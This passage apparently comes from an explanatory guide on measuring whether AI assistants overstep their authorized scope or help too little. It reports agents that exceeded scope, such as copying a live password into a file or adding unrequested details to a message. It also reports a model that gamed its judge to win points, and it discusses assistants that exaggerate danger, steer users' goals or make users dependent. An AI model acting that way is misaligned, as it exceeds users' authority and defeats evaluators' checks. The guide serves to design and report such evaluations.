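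Removing the paragraph also makes it less clear what the user has authorized, while the traps stay the same, so some of the extra oversteps may be reasonable readings of a vague request. Evaluators can check by asking several people which actions the shorter prompt permits. Actions they disagree about make poor traps.

### How SNARE changed the ranking

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a second benchmark by the same seven researchers, designed to provoke oversteps more actively. They ran each of 20 agent-model pairs 500 times. Their software steered the runs towards the kinds of scenario that had already produced oversteps, and added one or two small nudges to each. In one scenario, the user asked only to move an old database to a new layout, but all four agents also copied a live password into a file, although they could have referred to it by a variable name.

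Of the 10,000 runs, 19.5% were overeager, with rates from 4.8% to 57.2% across the pairs. OpenHands, the least overeager framework in the earlier benchmark, now had the highest average rate, at 36%, compared with 11 to 16% for the others. With Sonnet 4.6, its rate rose from 1.1% to 42.8%.

A change in scoring probably explains much of this reversal. *SNARE* uses traps, but it also flags any run that adds or deletes a file in the workspace, even if the user would have accepted the change. If OpenHands leaves more working files behind than the other frameworks, that alone would raise its rate. The steering is a less likely explanation, because oversteps were no more common in the later runs than in the earlier ones.

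In the slow-report case, the file rule would flag an assistant that saved a patch beside the code, but not one that rewrote the query inside an existing file, unless a trap covered that edit. Most users would probably mind the rewrite more, so evaluators should report stray files separately from changes to the user's own work.

The researchers call the 19.5% an elicitation rate, meaning how often their method can provoke overstepping, so it is also not an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary use. In both benchmarks the framework mattered more than the model, but the safest framework differed between them, so neither ranking is reliable enough to choose a product by.

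### Judging remarks, drafts, acts and silence

Coding benchmarks that check for forbidden changes can't measure whether the assistant should have spoken up. In *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 annotators sorted 8,000 responses from ten models acting as personal assistants into four levels. The 400 scenarios involve simulated email, calendars, chats, contacts and payments. In each scenario, the assistant sees what has happened up to a given moment, can search the user's records, and then either intervenes or does nothing.

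| Level | What the assistant does | In the slow-report case | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Observes, and may look things up | Reads the code and says nothing | 10.5% |
| 1 | Draws the user's attention | Says that the query is the cause | 69.2% |
| 2 | Prepares something | Drafts a patch | 4.2% |
| 3 | Acts | Rewrites the query | 16.1% |

The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave an acceptable response 72.9% of the time, and the worst 30.4%. Of the 3,575 rejected responses, 61.2% came too early or went too far.

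That figure combines two errors, acting too early and doing too much. A reminder that arrives a day early is annoying, but it doesn't exceed anyone's authority. About half of the rejected responses were premature and about a third were excessive, with some overlap. The excessive ones, which went beyond what the evidence or the user's authority supported, made up about 15% of all responses. That 15% is the more relevant figure for scope, though it includes some interventions that were only out of proportion.

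The action level alone doesn't show whether a response was excessive. In one scenario, the user's records authorize a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers", and both Qwen 3.8 27B and Claude Opus 5.5 sent a message without asking. Qwen sent exactly those words, and the annotator accepted it. Claude had also found the restriction, but it added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning, which the annotator judged excessive.

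Pei and colleagues also have annotators judge the assistant's silence, accepting it when the assistant was right to hold back and rejecting it when the user needed help. Scoring silence gives the assistant credit for leaving people alone when it should. Some silences have to be marked wrong, because otherwise an assistant that did nothing would get a perfect score.

Counting only acceptable interventions can favour a model that annotators found less acceptable overall. At the same 623 moments, Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened 29 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. It had 6 points more acceptable interventions but 21 points fewer acceptable silences, so its overall acceptability was 15 points lower.

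The scores depend on a single verdict for each response, from annotators with broadly similar backgrounds. The scenarios are invented, and in each one a need eventually becomes urgent, after earlier moments when speaking would be premature. A different mix of moments would change the share of premature responses, so the 61.2% doesn't describe everyday use.

### What developers ask of their models

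The 2025 version of OpenAI's rules treats scope as an agreement between the user and the assistant. The agreement covers which subtasks the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop to ask. The assistant has to stay within the agreement even when going further seems to be in the user's interest. If a wider scope would give a much better result, it should tell the user and ask for approval. For the slow report, that means mentioning the query and waiting for approval.

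OpenAI also proposed recording the scope in a structured form, with fields such as permitted tools, a maximum cost and a latest time. Evaluators can compare such a record with the log automatically. Any helper agents the assistant uses have to work under the same scope. In one example, a user wants to clear out old promotional emails, and the assistant offers to archive rather than delete them so that the user can recover any it misjudges.

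OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, more capable models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a blogger's comparison of the two versions, points out that users can now explicitly override the rule on controlling side effects. The rule previously belonged to the highest level, which only OpenAI could change. He regrets the change, but also reports an AI model's reading that it makes no practical difference.

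The new version also warns models not to treat a prediction of what the user might eventually choose as "a decision the user has already made". This applies to benefit estimates because even an accurate prediction that the user would approve the rewrite is not approval.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue. Rules are easier to turn into pass-or-fail checks than character, which takes more cases and more human judgment to assess. Neither document is evidence of how a model behaves, and OpenAI said in 2025 that its models did not yet fully follow its rules.

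### Too much initiative, or too little

Whether assistants seem to do too much or too little depends partly on which errors a test can detect. The Overeager benchmark and SNARE count only unauthorized actions, so they can't detect when an assistant does too little. ProactBench scores only moments that call for a contribution, and it found models too passive. Proactivity-Gym found the same for tasks that users had fully delegated.

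HALO can detect both overreach and insufficient help. About 27% of all responses were premature or excessive, while about 10% offered too little help or none when the user needed it. But the balance differed between reminders and actions. Among rejected responses with good timing, 53% of the reminders were insufficient, whereas 76% of the actions were excessive.

More useful reminders may also require more access to the user's data. Annotators accepted 59% of reminders when the assistant had read the contents of the user's files or databases, compared with 41% when it hadn't. Comparing responses at the same moments reduces the difference to about 9 percentage points. But some of what the assistant reads may be data the user never gave it permission to read, and evaluators who measure only the quality of the advice will miss this.

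Evaluators who use a strict scope rule as the only score can end up rewarding silence. These invented results come from 100 tasks, 40 of which contain a problem worth mentioning.

| Assistant | Tasks with an unauthorized act | Problems mentioned, of 40 | Silent when there was nothing to add, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always silent | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Careful | 2 | 32 | 51 |
| Eager | 15 | 36 | 20 |

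The silent assistant has the best overstep rate, although it missed all 40 problems. It decided correctly whether to speak in 60 tasks, compared with 83 for the careful assistant and 56 for the eager one. The careful assistant is best by this count, but the silent one still scores higher than the eager one because most of these tasks had nothing to mention. The mix of tasks in a test should therefore resemble the mix in real use, or evaluators should report the columns separately.

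A loose rule is easiest to defend for small, reversible steps because, as OpenAI warned in 2025, people who have to confirm every trivial action may start approving everything automatically. The case for a strict rule is strongest when an action is hard to undo, such as deleting the only copy of a password file. Most of the disagreement goes away if the strict rule covers only actions and access to private data, so that an assistant can comment freely on the query but not rewrite it unasked.

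Evaluators should not count a question as a breach of scope, because it leaves the decision with the user, and under OpenAI's rule the assistant should ask. Qu and colleagues consider it a gap that their benchmark ignores agents that ask to do something forbidden, such as switching off a security check, but counting these requests as breaches would teach assistants to stop asking. If the proposal is bad, evaluators should instead lower the assistant's score for advice.

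### A checklist for evaluators

1. **List the authorized actions before the run.** For the cache, the list might include editing the report's code, creating cache files and running the tests. Add the data that the assistant may read, and have several people check the list against the user's actual words. Test each request with and without an explicit statement of the limits.
2. **Log every change and every sensitive read.** Save the state before and after, and record built-in tools, messages, purchases and calls to outside services as well as shell commands. Comparing only the final files would miss an email or a file that the assistant created and then deleted.
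3. **Score mentions and acts separately.** Judge a remark by whether it was useful and well timed, and an act first by whether the user had authorized it. Treat drafts as acts if they change the user's files. Report the number of breaches and how serious and reversible they were, and keep them out of the average benefit.
4. **Include cases where silence is right.** Some tasks should contain nothing worth mentioning, and some should contain a problem that isn't yet worth raising. Others should need a remark or contain clear permission to act, so that an assistant can't pass by doing nothing.
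5. **Run enough cases for the risk.** If an assistant commits no breaches in 500 independent runs, its true rate on such tasks could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 6 in every 1,000. That may be tolerable for stray files, but not for deleted customer data.

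## Combining benefit, cost and scope in one assessment

An assistant has to decide whether to make a suggestion before anyone knows how the task will end. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, proposed that it should act only if the expected value of acting is higher than that of doing nothing. His example was LookOut, a program that estimated from an email whether its reader wanted to schedule a meeting and could then open the calendar.

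### When speaking pays

Suppose a needed suggestion about the slow report saves 60 minutes, a mistaken one loses 15, and reading either costs 3. Speaking then gains 57 minutes if the user needs the suggestion and loses 18 if not. If p is the probability that the user needs it, the two balance when

57p − 18(1 − p) = 0, so p = 18/75 = 24%.

An unrequested suggestion has a positive expected value only when the probability that the user needs it is above L/(L + G), where G is the gain from speaking when the user needs the suggestion and L is the loss when they don't.

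The threshold depends on the user's situation. If the user is concentrating hard and the interruption takes 10 minutes instead of 3, the threshold rises to 25/75, or 33%. It falls if the user is in a hurry and would lose more from silence. The 60 minutes must be time saved relative to the original path. If half of the users who need the suggestion would have found the repeated query just as quickly on their own, the average saving is 30 minutes and the threshold is 40%.

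Horvitz adds the option of first asking whether the user needs the suggestion, which creates two thresholds. Suppose a question takes 2 minutes and the user always answers it correctly. Asking then gains 55 minutes if the user needs the suggestion and loses 2 minutes if not. The assistant should stay silent if the probability that the user needs the suggestion is below about 4%, ask if it is between 4% and 89%, and make the suggestion without asking if it is above 89%. The middle range is this wide only because the example assumes a reliable answer. A user who has no idea why the report is slow may not know whether they need advice about the query.

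An assistant that stays silent can also speak later, as Tang and colleagues point out. If there is a 30% chance that the user needs help, speaking now gains 4.5 minutes on average. If waiting would make it clear whether the user needs help but reduce the saving to 50 minutes, it would gain an average of 0.30 × 47, or about 14 minutes. Waiting is then better, even though 30% is above the threshold for speaking.

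Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, use a similar rule for language models. Their assistant speaks only if the probability that the user will accept is at least

F / (F + pM),

where F is the cost of an unwanted suggestion and M is the cost of missing a needed one. With costs of 18 and 57 minutes, the threshold is 24% if the user certainly needs help and 39% if the chance is one in two. Because the rule predicts acceptance, it shares the flaws of the acceptance rate. It also needs accurate probabilities. In a test with poorly calibrated estimates of need, a fixed threshold of 50% did better than one that varied with need. The fixed threshold scored 81% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed opportunities and false alarms, and the varying one scored 70%.

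Evaluators who have estimated a suggestion's average effect can apply the same rule without knowing which users needed the suggestion. If an extra success is worth 60 minutes and an interruption takes 3, the suggestion is worth making in any kind of situation where it raises the success rate by more than 3/60, or 5 percentage points.

### Three assistants compared

Suppose a company tests three assistants. For each one, it shows suggestions in 1,000 sessions and withholds them in another 1,000. Each assistant makes at most one suggestion per session. The invented results below are for the sessions with suggestions shown.

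| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 600 | 150 | 150 |
| Accepted | 400 | 90 | 90 |
| Extra successes | 30 | 27 | 40 |
| Value at 60 minutes each | 1,800 | 1,620 | 2,400 |
| Interruptions at 3 minutes each | 1,800 | 450 | 450 |
| Net benefit in minutes | 0 | 1,170 | 1,950 |
| Sessions with an action outside the scope | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The extra successes are counted after subtracting any tasks the suggestions caused to fail. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) scores interventions on software agents in the same way.

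A has the most acceptances, and C has the highest net benefit. If the company requires its assistant to stay within scope, C is ruled out, and B is better than A, which interrupts users 450 more times for only three more successes.

The ranking of A and B hardly depends on how much time an interruption is assumed to take from the user, since A beats B only if it takes less than 24 seconds. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, recommend reporting such break-even values because users differ in how much they value their attention. In their tests on simulated customers, limiting agents to between one and three questions reduced the demand on users' attention by 36 to 73% and kept 86 to 94% of the task reward. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the user. Their measure of demand doesn't just count interruptions, but gives more weight to questions that are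 hard to read or that the agent could have answered itself.

The ranking of B and C is less certain. If 60% of tasks succeed without a suggestion, the 95% interval for C's lead of 780 minutes runs from about −480 to 2,040. Even ignoring C's breaches, the company would need a larger trial to be confident that C is more useful.

### A penalty or a requirement

One way to include scope is to subtract a fixed penalty for each breach. *PASK* (2026), a system for proactive assistants, already subtracts a weighted penalty for interruption from the value of its help, and a breach could add another penalty. C leads B by 780 minutes and has 12 breaches, so C ranks higher unless the penalty is more than 65 minutes per breach.

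The case for a penalty is that it can vary with the seriousness of a breach and makes evaluators state how much benefit they would give up to avoid one. But the user whose data the assistant deletes may not be among those who gained from its help. Tang and colleagues argue that authorization must limit what an assistant may do, because a large enough benefit can always outweigh a penalty. They treat interruptions and questions as costs.

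*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) makes a similar argument about training neural networks. A developer who lowers a penalty relaxes the requirement, but the change can look like routine tuning. A stated limit is easier to check, and anyone can see when it changes.

A fixed penalty may also fail to select the best option within a limit. Suppose the company would tolerate up to five minor breaches per 1,000 sessions, and a fourth assistant, D, has a net benefit of 1,300 minutes and four breaches. D is the best assistant within the limit, but no penalty selects it, because a penalty below 65 minutes selects C and a penalty above 65 minutes selects B.

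However, a pass-or-fail requirement can be too strict. If each of C's 12 breaches was a stray file that takes a minute to delete, rejecting C would deprive users of 768 minutes of net benefit to spare them 12 minutes of deleting files. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit quantities with no clear line between acceptable and unacceptable, and recommend "penalties for soft preferences and constraints for non-negotiable requirements".

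For an assistant, that suggests making it a requirement to avoid serious breaches, such as deleting data, sending messages or reading passwords without permission, and applying a small penalty for trivial ones. Evaluators have to decide before they see the results which breaches are trivial. If users don't mind stray files, the next version of the scope can allow them.

The company may not have to choose between B and C, because it could make C ask before acting outside its scope. Twelve questions at 3 minutes each would reduce C's net benefit to 1,914 minutes if every user agreed. If every user refused, C would lose at most 12 extra successes and still have a net benefit of at least 1,194 minutes, slightly more than B's.

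### Using the score to train an assistant

A score that works for comparing finished assistants can fail as a training reward, because training reinforces any behavior that raises the score. Suppose an assistant earns a point whenever it makes a suggestion and the task succeeds. On easy tasks, users succeed 90% of the time with or without its advice. On hard ones, advice raises success from 30% to 55%. The assistant earns an average of 0.90 points per suggestion on easy tasks and 0.55 on hard ones, so it learns to make suggestions where they make no difference. Bad advice also earns a point when the user gets lucky, and although luck averages out over many tasks, suggestions on easy tasks still earn more.

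Developers can remove the advantage of easy tasks when the adviser's user is a software agent, because they can restart the agent from a saved state. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to advise an agent partway through a task. The adviser wrote 16 pieces of advice for the same saved state, and the agent finished the task once with each. They credited each piece of advice according to how its result compared with the average of the 16. An easy task gave no piece of advice an advantage, because all 16 were tried on the same task.

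On MuSiQue, a question-answering benchmark, the adviser raised the agent's success rate from 22% to 47%. It also helped models that weren't involved in its training. The success rate of Kimi K3, a much larger model, rose from 39% to 51% with the adviser's help but fell to 30% with advice from an untrained copy of Kimi K3. The agents chose when to ask for advice, so these results show that the adviser learned what to say, but not whether it learned when to interrupt.

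An assistant can't learn when to stay silent if its advice is compared only with other advice. It needs some comparison with silence. Suppose an agent would succeed 80% of the time alone and 50% to 70% of the time with advice, depending on the advice. The best advice still earns credit for beating the group's average, even though silence would have been better. Polezhaev and colleagues also tried subtracting the agent's success rate without advice, which would give all of this advice negative credit. In their single comparison, that version improved early but later fell behind. They measured it on only 20 tasks and draw no firm conclusion.

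Evaluators can't restart a person from the same point to compare outcomes with and without a suggestion, so they would have to reward an assistant for people based on the estimated average effect in each kind of situation. Training will then exploit errors in the estimates. Suppose suggestions have no effect in any of 20 kinds of situation, and evaluators estimate each effect from 100 suggestions shown and 100 withheld. The highest of the 20 estimates will typically be about 13 percentage points by chance. An assistant that learned to make suggestions only in that situation would appear successful even though its suggestions had no effect.

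Checking the estimate on new data may not expose this error if evaluators use a model to fill in the missing outcomes, because the second model can repeat the first one's systematic errors (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026, *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*). They simulated the assignment of refugees to cities so that no method could beat random assignment, yet the usual model-based evaluation still reported employment gains of around 60%.

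The remedy is to use inverse propensity weighting to test the trained policy on real outcomes from randomized cases held out of training. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) trains policies to do well on such a test, giving up some expected benefit for stronger statistical evidence of an improvement.

Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, found that a general training penalty for bothering the user reduced the demands on the user but could also make the agent worse at its task. They replaced it with examples of good planning and with narrower penalties, including one for turning to the user twice in a row without gathering information in between. In one of their tasks, a small model trained this way scored 0.69 and involved the user in 21% of its actions, compared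 with 0.53 and 38% for an earlier method. The user in these tasks was simulated by a program or another language model.

### Ways to game the score

An assistant doesn't need to intend any deception to game its score, because training reinforces whatever behaviour the score rewards.

| What raises the score | Check |
|---|---|
| Confusing the judge | Score the assistant again with a different judge and with real outcomes |
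| Exaggerating danger | Compare its forecasts with what happens when the software withholds the warning |
| Steering users towards measurable goals | Use the goal the user stated beforehand, and count changes of goal |
| Speaking where success was likely anyway | Withhold suggestions at random and estimate the effect in each kind of situation |
| Making users dependent | Keep a group that never has the assistant, and test users' unaided work |

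Yao and colleagues observed the first problem in a model trained with the earlier method. It learned to write long answers that confused the judge into awarding undeserved points or revealing the hidden solution. With a different judge, the model's score was only 15% of its training score, compared with 58% for a model trained with their own method. A related problem is described in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), which rewards a model for asking informative questions. If the model in training also calculates the reward, the reward can drift because the judge changes during training. The scoring model should therefore stay fixed.

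Exaggeration is harder to catch because it may improve the results of a randomized trial. Suppose following a suggestion raises success by 25 points, and 40% of users follow an accurate version while 60% follow an alarming one. If the additional followers gain as much as the others, the effect of showing the suggestion rises from 10 points to 15. This benefit is real, but it comes from misleading people, so evaluators should check separately whether the assistant's warnings are true. If the assistant estimates a 30% chance of failure in each of 100 cases where the software withholds the warning, about 30 should fail if the estimates are accurate. Evaluators can check the most serious warnings on a test copy.

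Scoring suggestions against the user's original goal removes the reward for steering people towards goals that are easier to measure. If users change their goals much more often with suggestions than without them, evaluators should also read a sample of the conversations to find out why.

Withholding suggestions keeps them from being credited with tasks that would have succeeded anyway, and it also reveals harm. In the critic experiments by Vasudev and colleagues, no version of the critic improved any of the three agents on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks. They estimate that even perfect prediction of failure would have added only 4 to 8 percentage points. They recommend a pilot of 50 tasks to decide whether to intervene at all. A pilot that small takes little work, but its estimates are rough. In their own pilot, the agent failed so often that they had only five or six tasks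 per run from which to estimate the harm to successful runs.

Dependence can raise the score even in a well-run randomized trial, because lost skill shows up as a benefit. Unrequested help may be especially risky for learners. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026) cites research suggesting that help given before a student has struggled can remove the opportunity to learn.

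Polezhaev and colleagues warn that on self-contained problems, such as mathematical exercises, a software adviser can earn the most reward by solving the whole problem and letting the agent copy the answer. Long-term evidence about people is scarce. Tang and colleagues list 13 representative studies and datasets on proactive assistants, and none has a design that could identify long-term benefit.

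### A template for reporting results

A single net figure doesn't show the choices behind it, so a report should state those choices separately. The right-hand column contains the entries for assistant B.

| Item | What to report | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | What the assistant did when it didn't make the suggestion | It carried out the request and said nothing |
| Outcome | The user's goal, who checked it and when they fixed it | A fast report with correct figures; automated tests, written before the trial |
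| Time span | When measurement began and ended | From the moment B would have spoken until that evening |
| Assignment | Who or what received the suggestion, and how | Random by session, 1,000 in each group; warnings about data loss exempt |
| Effect, with interval | The effect of showing the suggestion | 18 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 28), or 27 extra successes per 1,000 sessions (12 to 42) |
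| Costs | Each cost, its assumed value and the break-even value | 150 interruptions at 3 minutes each; B stays ahead of silence up to 10.8 minutes each |
| Scope breaches | Number, seriousness and the highest rate the data allow | None in 1,000 sessions; the true rate could be as high as about 0.3% |
| Untested assumptions | What would change the conclusion if it were false | An extra success is worth 60 minutes; suggestions don't affect later sessions or colleagues; the repaired query keeps working after that evening |
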